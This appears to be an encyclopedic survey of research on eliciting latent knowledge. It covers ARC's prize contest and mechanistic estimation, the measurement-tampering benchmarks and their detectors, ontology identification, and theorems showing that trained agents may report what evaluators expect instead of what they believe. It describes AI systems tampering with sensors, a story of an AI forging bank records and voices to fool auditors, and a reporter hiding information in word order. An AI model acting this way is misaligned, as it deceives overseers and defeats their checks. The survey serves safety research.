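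### The prize contest and later work

When the report came out, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center then offered prizes for new proposals. In an early round it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of the people a total of $70,000. By the end of the contest, which ran through the following January and February, it had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The centre did not regard the problem as solved. It later published a paper on the "presumption of independence", the practice of treating two quantities as unrelated until there is reason to think otherwise, and described formalising this practice as an open problem central to its approach to ELK.

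The Alignment Research Center has since moved from training reporters to explaining how neural networks produce their behaviour. A post about 2025 on the centre's blog describes the fastest theoretical progress its author had seen there since 2022. The centre is also running a contest with the company AIcrowd for better ways to estimate the behaviour of simple neural networks with random weights.

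The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account of the agenda, explains the kind of estimate involved with an example from number theory. The task is to estimate the average of a function over the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰, or about a billion. The function is +1 if a number has an even count of prime factors and −1 if the count is odd. Suppose you check 1,000 numbers and find 520 even counts and 480 odd ones, so their values add up to 40. In ordinary sampling, you assume that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones, which gives an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. In a mechanistic estimate, you start by assuming that even and odd counts balance out, and use the checked numbers only to correct their own share of the total. This gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

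The mechanistic estimate can be badly wrong if the assumption of balance is false. But it does not rely on good behaviour in tested cases as evidence about untested ones, which matters for a model that behaves well only when someone is checking. The centre hopes to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour from a network's internal workings, without first seeing an example of such behaviour, and then to train the network until the estimate is acceptably low.

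The plan also addresses the attack that relied on an unknown fact about transistors. The 2021 reporter had to extract such facts from a finished predictor, and arguments from cryptography suggest that recovering all of them this way could be infeasible. The centre now wants to monitor training and add each new fact to the estimator as the network learns it, even if no person understands the fact. This is still mostly an aspiration. According to the post, the centre doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find such structure and use it in an estimate.

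Mechanistic anomaly detection is the work closest to the SmartVault. It aims to determine whether an outcome looks good for the right reasons or because someone hacked the cameras. According to the Alignment Research Center post, nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the centre has mostly set it aside while it works on explaining ordinary behaviour.

Christiano returned to the centre as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives. His earlier 50% estimate was for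 a different question, whether a solution to ELK exists at all. He still believes that explanations could help define training objectives by the causes of what the cameras show, but says the centre has spent little time on this recently because finding any explanations at all will probably be harder.

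## Test datasets for measurement tampering

To find out how often training produces a human simulator, researchers need cases in which they know what happened but can keep that information out of the training data. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four text datasets of this kind, including a version of the SmartVault in computer code. The paper describes its experiments as the first to use several measurements of one outcome in the way that the theoretical work on ELK had suggested.

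Each example has an input, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome, which the researchers hide during training. In the trusted set, every measurement matches the true outcome. This set represents behaviour that people understand well enough to rule out tampering. The untrusted set is more varied and harder, and some of its examples involve tampering, but these are not labelled in the training data.

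An example whose measurements are all positive is a real positive if the outcome happened and a fake positive if it did not. A detector has to distinguish the two, and its AUROC measures how reliably it scores real positives above fake ones. A perfect human simulator would get 0.5, because the measurements are all positive in both cases.

### Diamonds, profits, rewritten texts and functions

In the diamond dataset, a short Python program puts a diamond in a vault, which is a list of objects. Code for a protector and a robber then acts on the list. The measurements are the highest shine and highest hardness of any object in the vault, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". The hidden outcome is whether the list still contains the diamond.

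In one fake positive, the protector's code adds a rock as hard as a diamond, makes the shine measurement always return the diamond's value, and makes the vault always print "Diamond". The robber's code then removes the diamond. The rock passes the hardness check and the other two measurements no longer depend on the vault's contents, so all three measurements are positive.

The researchers wrote 29 templates for actions that never lead to tampering and 76 for harder ones. They used these to generate 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives and 10% are fakes, so one in five programs with three good measurements is a fake.

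The second dataset consists of stories by the language model GPT-4 about an AI system that must earn a set profit by a deadline. An auditor will check the bank's website, phone the bank and go through the transactions. Each story describes the system's plan but ends before the system carries it out, so GPT-4 also predicts what each check would find and whether the account would really hold the money, which is the hidden outcome. In one fake positive, the system has two months to earn $5 billion and plans a copy of the bank's website, forged records and synthetic voices for invented customers. In other stories, the system really earns the money by hacking, so criminal-sounding words don't reveal whether the money is real.

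The third dataset, on text properties, is the most contrived. Each input is a passage with a list of rules for rewriting it, such as "if the tone is technical, add happy anticipation". If the passage meets the last rule's condition, that rule adds joy, predictions and a film reference, and the measurements check the rewritten text for these three things. The hidden outcome is whether the passage meets that condition. In one fake positive, a patent for an engine part does not meet the condition, but three other rules add happy anticipation, a discussion of prediction markets and a reference to an action film.

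In the fourth dataset, the task is to determine whether a function is correct. The input contains a task description, five to ten test cases and the function, and the measurements are the test results. In a simplified example, a function should add two numbers but doubles the first. It passes the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 but would fail 1 + 2. The trusted set contains only functions of at most four lines, and the researchers removed any that were wrong but passed some tests.

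### Turning a predictor into a detector

A language model reads each input and learns to predict the measurements. Its internal vector at the end of the input serves as the latent state. Most detectors are probes, which are linear readouts of that vector. Roger and colleagues hope that a model must infer whether the diamond is still in the vault before it can predict the vault's measurements.

Two simple baselines test how well ordinary training detects tampering. One fine-tunes the model on the trusted set alone to predict whether all the measurements are positive. This detects fake positives if the true outcome is easier to learn than the measurements. The other fine-tunes the model on both sets to predict every measurement, and can separate real from fake positives only if the model is less confident about the fakes. The other techniques start from this second model. The ceiling for performance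 is a probe trained on the true outcomes of untrusted examples, which a real overseer would not have.

One option is to train a new probe on the trusted set, much as Christiano and colleagues' simplest proposal is to train a reporter on easy questions. This option has the same weakness, because a probe that predicts the measurements fits the trusted labels as well as one that predicts the outcome.

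The tamper-evidence probe learns from failed tampering attempts. Suppose the protector's code had left the printed contents alone. The shine and hardness measurements would still be positive, but the printout would show a rock, and the disagreement would reveal that something was wrong. Roger and colleagues train a probe to distinguish untrusted examples with disagreeing measurements from trusted examples, then apply it to examples where all the measurements are positive. This works if the model represents successful tampering in much the same way as failed tampering. They speculate that traces of tampering may make it easier to detect than other facts that a model represents but people can't check.

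The dirtiness probe is trained to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted positives, which include both real and fake successes. It relies on the fakes differing more from the trusted examples than the real successes do. If they do, the probe should give the fakes the highest probability of being untrusted.

Probing after concept erasure removes information about the measurements from the vector before training a probe on the trusted set. The researchers subtract the average vector of untrusted examples with some negative measurement from the average vector of untrusted positives, and delete this direction from every vector. Consider a latent state of two numbers, where a is 1 if all the measurements are positive, b is 1 if the diamond is there, and both are otherwise 0. If 80% of the positives are real, the average positive is (1, 0.8) and the average negative is (0, 0). Deleting the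 direction between them leaves only the combination b − 0.8a:

| Example | a | b | b − 0.8a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real positive | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Negative | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fake positive | 1 | 0 | −0.8 |

A probe trained on trusted examples learns to classify 0.2 as positive and 0 as negative, so it ranks fakes below both. If half the positives were fake, b − 0.5a would remain, and the gap between trusted positives and negatives would grow from 0.2 to 0.5. This fits the researchers' finding that concept erasure outperforms the other probes when fakes are common.

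Exclusion fine-tuning changes the model itself. It assumes that the model computes whether the diamond is there, computes separate clues about tampering with each measurement, and then combines them. Roger and colleagues keep training the overall prediction, that all the measurements are positive, on everything except the untrusted positives, which are the only examples in which tampering makes every measurement positive. They train only the predictions of individual measurements on those examples. The overall prediction should then depend on the diamond and not on the clues.

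### Scores against the baselines and the ceiling

The researchers used the smallest language model that could predict each dataset's measurements well. The prediction scores in the table are AUROCs for individual measurements and for the overall prediction.

| Dataset | Model and number of parameters | Measurement prediction | Best detector without true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | CodeGen, 350 million | 0.93–0.97 | Tamper-evidence probe, well above the baselines |
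| Stories | Pythia, 1.4 billion | 0.91–0.92 | Tamper-evidence probe, well above the baselines but far from the ceiling |
| Text properties | MPT, 7 billion | 0.75–0.84 | Tamper-evidence probe, above the baselines but far from the ceiling |
| Functions | CodeGen, 2 billion | 0.77–0.80 | A simple baseline |

On the diamond data, the tamper-evidence probe scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. Concept erasure also beat the baselines. Roger and colleagues write in one place that no technique comes close to the ceiling, but in another that four do.

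The success of exclusion fine-tuning probably has little to do with the reasoning behind it. Exclusion alone, without the extra training on individual measurements, scored 0.90. The detectors also did about as well when random letters replaced the Python keywords and common words, which suggests that the model relied mostly on patterns in the generated programs rather than on its knowledge of Python.

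The diamond test excludes examples in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have read positive even without it. These examples make up half of the generated data. The researchers kept them for training but removed them from the test because they were willing to accept either a diamond detector or a tampering detector. The scores therefore don't show how a detector would rate a safe diamond when a measurement has been tampered with.

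On the stories, a probe trained on the true outcomes was almost perfect, so the model's internal vector contained the answer and the fault, by the replacement test, was in the readouts. Probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5, meaning they usually rated fakes above real successes. A perfect human simulator would have done better. This is direct evidence that training on easy cases can produce a bad reporter.

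For the functions, even training on the true outcomes gave poor results, which Roger and colleagues consider the main reason every detector scored low. The detectors also scored well below what training on the true outcomes achieved, so the problem seems to lie in both the model and the detectors. A model can predict a test result by checking only the lines of code that the test runs, without computing whether the whole function is correct.

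The tamper-evidence probe stopped working when the researchers added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's findings would conflict and whether there would be evidence of tampering. All the known tampering in the probe's training data had left evidence, so "the auditor will find evidence" fitted the labels as well as "someone tampered". But tampering that succeeds completely leaves no evidence, and this is the case the detector is meant to catch. Training a whole model from scratch on the same labels worked better, with some versions scoring between 0.90 and 0.95.

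AUROC measures how well a detector ranks examples, but using the detector requires a threshold. To choose one for the diamond data, the researchers fitted two bell curves to the scores of unlabelled positives, one for the presumed fakes and one for the presumed real successes. They aimed to let through 5% of the fakes. The tamper-evidence probe let through 3.8% and the dirtiness probe 3.5%. They expect setting a threshold this way to be harder on realistic data, where different kinds of tampering may produce several clusters of scores.

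### Tampering that nobody searched for

Roger and colleagues came up with the tampering in the diamond dataset and prompted GPT-4 to write it into the stories. None of their experiments included a system that searched for actions the detector would miss. A planner might well find such actions, just as the planners on the Wall task found plans that their world model scored too highly.

Optimisation would also make the tamper-evidence probe harder to train. If disagreement between measurements counts against a plan, training favours plans that either succeed or tamper without leaving a trace, so the probe has few failed tampering attempts to learn from. The researchers suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, or that developers could train a version of the system to tamper in a safer environment and collect its failed attempts.

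Two of the datasets lack informative failures because in one, a wrong function can pass some tests and fail others without any tampering, and in the other, the text measurements can disagree by chance. This may explain the weaker results on both, though the researchers can't tell whether their techniques failed for realistic reasons or because the datasets were unrealistic.

A probe for evidence of tampering may also flag failed attacks by outsiders. If a thief attacks the cameras and the vault's AI system protects them, the diamond is safe and the measurements are accurate, but the attack might still leave evidence, just as a successful one might.

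GPT-4 supplied the hidden outcomes for the stories, so asking a capable model directly would solve that dataset. Roger and colleagues chose not to rely on this because they expect it to fail when a model can work out things that people can't. The model would then probably answer with what people believe.

### Later tests

Few later studies seem to use these datasets. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) tried a different technique, ACE, on the diamond and story data. ACE trains two classifiers that must both match the labels on the trusted set. It then finds the untrusted examples on which the two are most likely to disagree (10% of them in these experiments) and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently there. The aim is for one classifier to track the outcome and the other to track the measurements.

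Real successes almost always have positive measurements, so when the measurements and the outcome disagree, the measurements should be positive and the outcome negative. The researchers can therefore tell in advance which classifier should be the detector. ACE also ignores the measurements on untrusted examples, so it might still work against a system that leaves no failed tampering attempts behind.

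On the diamond data, ACE came within one percentage point of the tamper-evidence probe. On the stories, it clearly beat the baselines but not the probe. The probe scored 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories, compared with the 0.95 and 0.86 that Daniels and colleagues cite from the 2023 experiments. (The text of the 2023 paper gives 0.93 for the diamonds.) Daniels and colleagues suspect that the random starting weights and the order of the training data caused the difference, and they warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly. Their model for the stories was also slightly smaller, with 1 billion parameters. The probe's two scores on the stories differ by about 0.1, which is more than the gaps between the leading techniques on the diamonds, so small differences in these rankings mean little.

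Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that ACE's two classifiers may learn to disagree over features unrelated to the outcome. They also used fixed data and small language models, so their results don't show how these detectors would perform on the much larger models of 2026.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests a related approach on language models deliberately trained to have quirks. The detectors use a model's internal features to flag examples that differ substantially from the training environment. Some detectors separated normal from anomalous examples very well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful when the stakes are low, and that high-stakes use will probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

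## When the model has no variable for the harm

The tampering detectors all relied on a pattern in a language model's internal vector that corresponds to a human statement, such as "the diamond is still in the vault". An accurate model may have no such pattern, just as a model of the shed might have no single variable for fire. Even designers who want an honest readout then have to work out which internal states count as a diamond. Researchers call this problem ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things and states a model uses to describe the world.

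### Carrying a goal from one model to another

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent whose programmers wrote its first model by hand and defined its goal on that model's states. The agent later adopts a more accurate model. For example, the goal might be to keep a room at a certain temperature, which the old model calculated from the movement of atoms. A new quantum model may contain no atoms for that definition to refer to. A goal defined on the agent's observations would still apply, but de Blanc rejects this because the agent could manipulate its observations.

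He instead translates each state of the new model into the old one and applies the old goal there. Both models have a finite number of states. For each action a, a matrix Tᵃ gives the probabilities of the next state, and a matrix A gives the probabilities of each observation. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. Let F translate new states into old ones and G translate old states into new ones, with probabilities where no single state fits. De Blanc looks for the F and G that minimise

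Σₐ [ D(T₁ᵃ ‖ G T₀ᵃ F) + D(T₀ᵃ ‖ F T₁ᵃ G) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀F) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁G)

Here D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero only if they are equal. The product G T₀ᵃ F, read from right to left, translates a new state into the old model, predicts the effect of the action there and translates the result back. If the translation is good, this prediction agrees with the one the new model makes directly.

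In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. A simple search from random starting values found several local optima, and the best of ten runs gave the translation in the table. The last column adds a harm to his example, an open hatch that the designers had marked at the third of the four old places.

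| New place | Old place | Translated harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |

The goal translates correctly because the right end of one model still corresponds to the right end of the other. The harm translates less well. The figure of 0.496 reflects the old model's lack of a middle place and is not evidence about the hatch, although it looks like a risk. A filter that refuses anything above 0.5 would let the agent stand in the middle place. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting state, but the middle place comes back as itself only about 28% of the time.

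Several translations can also fit equally well. Suppose a sealed pipe contains either water or acid. The agent can wait, which changes nothing, or flip a switch that replaces one liquid with the other, and its only sensor shows that the pipe is full. The new model also has two states, 1 and 2, which the switch exchanges. Matching state 1 with acid and state 2 with water gives a perfect score of zero, but so does the opposite match, which turns a rule against acid into a rule against water. The criterion therefore gives a confident but wrong match a better score than a translation that gives each state a 50% chance of being acid, which scores 8 bits at best because it can no longer predict what waiting and switching do.

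De Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the models, so the word "acid" cannot break the tie, but a new sensor could. If a paper strip turned red 60% of the time in acid and 40% of the time in water, the wrong match would score about half a bit worse than the right one.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. It also requires an old model that people wrote and understood. A learned latent state has no such predecessor, so the method has to translate between the AI's model and the one in people's heads.

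### Two models that share only their observations

A person's model of the world has four parts, (S, P, Ω, O). S is the set of histories the person can conceive of, P gives their probabilities, Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos, and O gives the observation each history would produce. The AI's model is (S′, P′, Ω, O′). The two models share only Ω. An honest answer to a question about the diamond requires a translation c from S′ to S, which turns the AI's history into one the person can understand.

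An obvious requirement is that a history and its translation produce the same video, O(c(s′)) = O′(s′). Suppose one video shows a diamond on its pedestal all night. The person can think of two histories that fit it: the diamond stays (99%), or a thief leaves a perfect fake (1%). The AI's model contains three:

| AI's history | Probability | Intended translation |
|---|---|---|
| A block of carbon atoms stays still | 98% | diamond stays |
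| The block shifts slightly as a lorry passes | 1% | diamond stays |
| A block of glass takes its place | 1% | fake |

Each of the three can be translated to either of the person's two histories, so 2³ = 8 translations match the video. Only two of them also match the probabilities, the intended translation and one that treats the glass as the diamond and the shaken diamond as a fake. Requiring the probabilities to match could also exclude the intended translation if the person's probabilities are wrong, as they would be for a plan that makes tampering likely in a way nobody understands.

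The human simulator of Christiano and colleagues skips c and goes through the video instead:

c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))

For each of the three histories, this gives a 99% chance that the diamond stayed. It matches the videos and the overall probabilities. The direct translator uses c, and specifying c means listing every correspondence between the two models. A preference for simple readouts may therefore favour the human simulator again.

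Extra conditions on the translation might exclude c*. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal by Sam Marks to penalise readouts whose answers change a lot when the world changes only slightly. For example, a robber might commit ten thefts, each time putting a screen in front of the camera in half the time it took before. The camera records the screen going up in the first nine thefts, but in the tenth it goes up between two frames. A human simulator's answer switches from "gone" to "present" at the tenth theft, while the direct translator's answers barely change.

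However, measuring a slight change in the world requires a distance measure, and the natural choice is distance between latent states. If the predictor represents the world as sentences, inserting "not" changes the latent state only slightly but greatly changes the world it describes. The direct translator would then be the one whose answers change sharply in response to a small change in the latent state.

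### When a translation must exist

Real minds may share concepts more readily than the search for extra conditions suggests. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that children learn a new word from a handful of examples, and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. Wentworth and Lorell look for a condition under which one agent's concept must be a function of another's, whatever model the other agent uses.

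They divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and assume that two agents, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of everything in them. Each agent also has a latent variable, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known. Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's if and only if X₁ and X₂ each determine her variable on their own.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example. Two distant regions of the gas have only their temperature in common, and a detailed description of either one reveals it. Any variable that explains the connection between them must therefore contain the temperature. The condition is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, and Alice's variable has to be a function of whichever he chooses. The theorem holds approximately if the conditions hold approximately.

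The temperature of the wax might meet the condition if two infrared cameras filmed different parts of the pan. A diamond's authenticity does not meet it when the fake is perfect, because no part of the footage determines the answer. The guarantee therefore does not cover the cases ELK is about. A translation may still exist in those cases, because the theorem shows only that Alice cannot count on one for every model Bob might have. Where the guarantee holds, it establishes that a suitable function exists but does not show how to find it.

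### Extending a concept from easy cases

In practice, people would find the readout function by labelling cases they understand and hoping that it extends the concept correctly to other cases. Some researchers suspect that no automatic procedure can do this safely from a finite set of easy cases. In their argument, the procedure must produce a readout that never answers "yes, the diamond is safe" when it is not, though it may wrongly answer "no". The readout must also correctly answer "yes" in at least one case that people could not have labelled.

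Suppose people can label every plan that uses only one of a vault's ten moving parts, and the procedure returns a readout that also identifies some safe plans that use two. Its "yes" answers are never wrong, so people can add them to the labels, train another predictor if necessary and run the procedure again. If every round adds new labels, the process ends only when the combined readouts classify every plan correctly.

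The proponents find this too good to be true, because extending a concept to strange cases seems to require knowing what people care about. Imagine a surgical robot turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ works, but the dog starves because its body can't use any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond does no harm. Someone who has never heard of mirror-image molecules could label thousands of dogs as healthy or sick, and nothing in the labels would show that mirroring matters for dogs and not for diamonds. The proponents acknowledge that they have not formally proved that this is impossible.

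The weakest step is the assumption that every round adds something. This requires the labels and predictors to always contain enough information for one more case, and if they don't, the process stops early. The argument also depends on "yes" answers never being wrong. If each round independently has a 99% chance of adding no mistakes, the chance of having no mistakes is 91% after nine rounds but below 1% after 500. Finally, the argument covers only questions with objective answers, so a case in which "healthy" has no settled meaning does not belong in the set.

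Another reply is to let the readout output "ambiguous". People only need a planner that looks for plans with a clear "yes", so the readout doesn't have to classify every arrangement of molecules. But it still has to detect where the concept stops being clear. The mirrored dog resembles a clear "yes" because every organ passes inspection. A rule against mirror images would catch it but not the next strange transformation. Treating everything unlike the training cases as ambiguous would be safer, but the readout might then also reject a diamond just because it was rotated.

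The remaining argument limits only what can be guaranteed. If the labels fit both a world where mirrored dogs thrive and one where they starve, a procedure that relies on the labels alone cannot safely answer "yes". The same limit applies to programs that learn to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, and those programs usually work.

### Interpretations that make any answer true

A readout can also fit every label without finding anything that the model represents. It acts as a dictionary that assigns each human word some function of the latent state, and a large network allows a huge number of dictionaries. One of them might assign "diamond" to the network's pattern for eggs if diamonds and eggs happened to appear together in the training cases. Four distinct latent vectors can be sorted into safe and harmful in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and a flexible enough readout can produce any of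 them. Its only limit is that it must give the same label to all situations in the same fiber, because they share a latent vector.

More labels eliminate accidental matches like the one with eggs, but not a readout that predicts the labeller's answer and then constructs a dictionary in which that answer is true. Logicians have known how to construct such a dictionary since Gödel proved that every consistent set of first-order sentences is true under some interpretation.

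Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how easy such interpretations can be to find. They study a test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers first choose a map between the network's internal vectors and the algorithm's variables. They then replace the part of the vector that supposedly holds one variable with the corresponding part from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This is stricter than comparing the network's answers with the algorithm's, because the variable has to affect what the network does.

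Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One assumption is that different inputs produce different internal vectors. They then tested untrained language models, with random weights, on a task that requires completing a sentence with the right person's name, and the match with the algorithm was still 100%.

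Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers disagree about whether linear maps allow too much or too little. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them non-linearly, but in 2025 nobody knew of a pretrained large language model that stored a causally active variable this way. Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for a perfect match became simpler as training progressed. A simple map is therefore some evidence that the network has learned the concept, although they see no principled way to decide how simple the map must be.

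A linear readout that fits the labels is better evidence than a flexible one, but it can still track the wrong thing. In the tampering experiments, linear probes ranked fake profits above real ones. One suggested remedy is to have interpretability researchers label what individual parts of the network compute, starting early in training when there is less to interpret. The readout would then have to account for the network's structure, but it would also learn the researchers' systematic mistakes.

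### Forcing the latent state into human vocabulary

Designers could avoid translation by making the model represent the world in human terms from the start. Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar won one of the Alignment Research Center's prizes for a proposal of this kind. In it, a network called the reporter receives the first part of a video and answers questions about it in ordinary language. Another network predicts the rest of the video from those answers alone. If the reporter only repeats what a person would believe, it leaves out whatever the person missed, so the predictions get worse and training penalises the reporter.

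The drawback is that the predictor loses every distinction for which people have no word. In 1763 "jade" covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that nobody could tell apart for another century. Suppose one of them cracks in a certain furnace and the other doesn't, and each makes up half of all jade stones. A predictor given only the label "jade" has to assign cracking a probability of 50%, and does one bit worse per stone than a predictor that distinguishes the minerals.

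Training also rewards any method of conveying that bit. The reporter could signal the mineral through word order, answering "yes, it is jade" for one and "it is jade, yes" for the other. The Alignment Research Center believes that such channels are essentially always available, and gave only honourable mentions to proposals that these channels defeat. Permitting only "yes" and "no" closes the word-order channel, and requiring the answers to be consistent with each other makes codes harder to construct.

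The reporter may still be able to hide information in its answers to questions that people cannot check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Leaving out irrelevant questions helps, but when tampering is possible, the footage cannot settle the question "has anyone tampered with the camera?", so the answer can become part of the code. The Alignment Research Center regards this as an additional pessimistic assumption, so a proposal could still win a prize if this was the only objection that defeated it.

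Even with every channel closed, the model would still lose predictive power. The loss may be small when a short summary is enough to predict the video, and large when the system's advantage comes from distinctions that people have never made. Designers who build the world model by hand accept the same loss from the start.

Another proposal is to compress the latent state until it can answer people's questions but can no longer reproduce the footage. The most compact summary might do this by keeping only what a person would believe, including any errors. Computing such a summary may not be feasible, and the Alignment Research Center expects that in practice the best compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

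### False or undefined

A badly translated harm definition can be false. If the specification for the pipe forbids water and permits acid, anyone who opened the pipe could see the mistake. This is a specification error, which a better sensor or better labels would correct.

The old definition of harm, however, assigns no value to the middle of the corridor, because even complete knowledge of the five places does not determine which of the four old places the middle one corresponds to. The designers have to find the hatch and write a new definition. Until they do, it is misleading to call the specification either right or wrong, and the more accurate model is not at fault.

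Jade falls between the two. If a process in the vault turned jadeite into nephrite, "the jade is still in the vault" would remain true by the usage of 1763. But if the owners valued the stone for something only jadeite provides, they would have suffered a loss that their definition could not express. They would probably have changed the definition if they had understood the process, but the readout was correct in the language they used.

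Software that returns a single number hides these differences. One fix is to calculate the harm under every translation that fits about equally well and use the highest value. Both states of the pipe then count as harmful, so the system avoids the pipe until someone adds a sensor. For the jade, the translations would include different ways people might refine the word. The harm is 0 if nephrite still counts as jade and 1 if it doesn't, so the system refuses the process and asks. A system whose model draws more distinctions that people lack will have to ask more often, and people will understand its questions less well.

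Defining harm by its consequences would reduce the number of such questions. People who disagree about whether a mirrored dog is healthy would still agree about whether it has starved. An event that nobody can describe is a threat mainly if it eventually leads to something people can describe, such as an injury or a loss of control. The model then has to predict far enough ahead to reach that consequence, and the latent state has to represent whatever leads to it.

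## What training on correct answers cannot guarantee

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that correct answers to training questions do not guarantee an honest readout, even if people and an AI system share concepts, so that "the diamond is in the vault" means the same to both. This turns part of the informal argument about the SmartVault into theorems. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, leads a programme that aims for trustworthy answers about unobserved facts without solving ELK.

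### A weather reporter and the sunshine

The theorems use causal influence diagrams, graphs whose arrows show which variables directly affect which others. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables describe an agent's choices, and a utility variable gives the score the agent is trained to maximise. An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent observes that variable before choosing.

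In the main example, a weather reporter receives a temperature M₁, a rainfall M₂, a wind speed M₃ and a question Q, and gives an answer D. The sunshine Y affects the measurements, so arrows run from Y to M₁, M₂ and M₃. Nobody measured the sunshine, so no arrow runs from Y to the answer D or to the score U. If the question is about temperature, the developers can set U = 1 when D matches M₁ and U = 0 otherwise, but they have no measurement to check an answer about sunshine against.

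Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who worked out its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but not for Johann Galle once he saw it through a telescope in 1846. In ELK, the relevant variables are those latent for the people asking, even if the AI system observes them directly.

Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a map that gives a policy for every possible change in the environment. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the score still depends on the real wind, which another station records. The best policy is then to ignore the gauge and infer the wind from the other measurements. An agent is robustly capable if its policy gets the highest expected score after every such change. No real system is this good, but the assumption excludes failures caused by ordinary incompetence.

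### Honest answers and true answers

The definitions need two diagrams, M* for the world as it is and Mᴬ for the world as the agent represents it. An answer D = y is truthful if Y = y. With o for everything the agent observes, the answer is honest if

Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | o) for every alternative ŷ

where the probabilities come from Mᴬ. An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess, whether or not the guess is right.

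A football referee who relies on linesmen can be honest and wrong for two reasons. The first is that the linesmen make mistakes. If they are right 99% of the time, the referee will sometimes pass on their errors, and nobody in the same position could do better. The second is that the referee misjudges how reliable the linesmen are. A referee with perfect linesmen may overrule a correct call because he wrongly believes that someone has bribed them.

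Honesty and truthfulness coincide if the agent's observations determine Y and the agent is capable enough. The observations determine Y if, for every possible o, one value of Y has probability 1 in M*. An earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote this paper, shows that an agent with a nearly optimal score under enough changes must have learned a nearly accurate causal model. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on the conditions and the agent's decision affects only its score. If the agent falls short of the best score by at most δ, it assigns the true value of Y a probability of at least 1 − cδ for some constant c, so its best guess is always correct when cδ is below one half.

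The condition on observations excludes many of the cases in earlier sections, such as the wax filmed only in colour. Rewarding true answers still favours honest ones in these cases, because an agent that can't be sure gets its highest expected score by giving its best guess. But it is hard to find someone who can tell which answers are true and should be rewarded.

### Mistakes that an agent can predict

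Developers usually have to rely on an evaluator, E, a person or a mechanism that judges each answer by its own best guess about Y. The score is then 1 if D = E and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, in some training condition σ and for some question,

the most probable value of E given o ≠ the most probable value of Y given o

with both probabilities taken from the real environment under σ. The first main theorem is that every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator. It answers with the verdict it expects from the evaluator, even where it believes something else. The human simulator from the SmartVault is the case in which the evaluator is a person. The proof is short, because the score depends only on agreement with E, so any agent that reported its own belief instead would lose points.

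Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or wrong, and an agent earns one point when its answer matches her label. The agent always recognises a certain bug, but the engineer sometimes misses it, in cases the agent can't predict. If she misses it 40% of the time, "wrong" is still the most likely label, so the honest answer scores best. If she misses it 60% of the time, answering "correct" earns 0.6 points on average and answering "wrong" earns 0.4, so the best-scoring agent approves code that it represents as faulty.

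This cut-off at one half exists because the agent must choose a single answer. A readout that reports probabilities and learns from the same labels goes wrong at lower miss rates. At a miss rate of 40%, its best prediction of the label is a 40% chance of "correct", although the code is certainly wrong. Similarly, if a labeller misses even a minority of hazards of a recognisable kind, a latent safety filter's predicted risk for those hazards can fall below its threshold.

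### Two goals with the same training score

The second main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in the set S of training conditions but would be wrong in some condition σ̃ outside S. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on S, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

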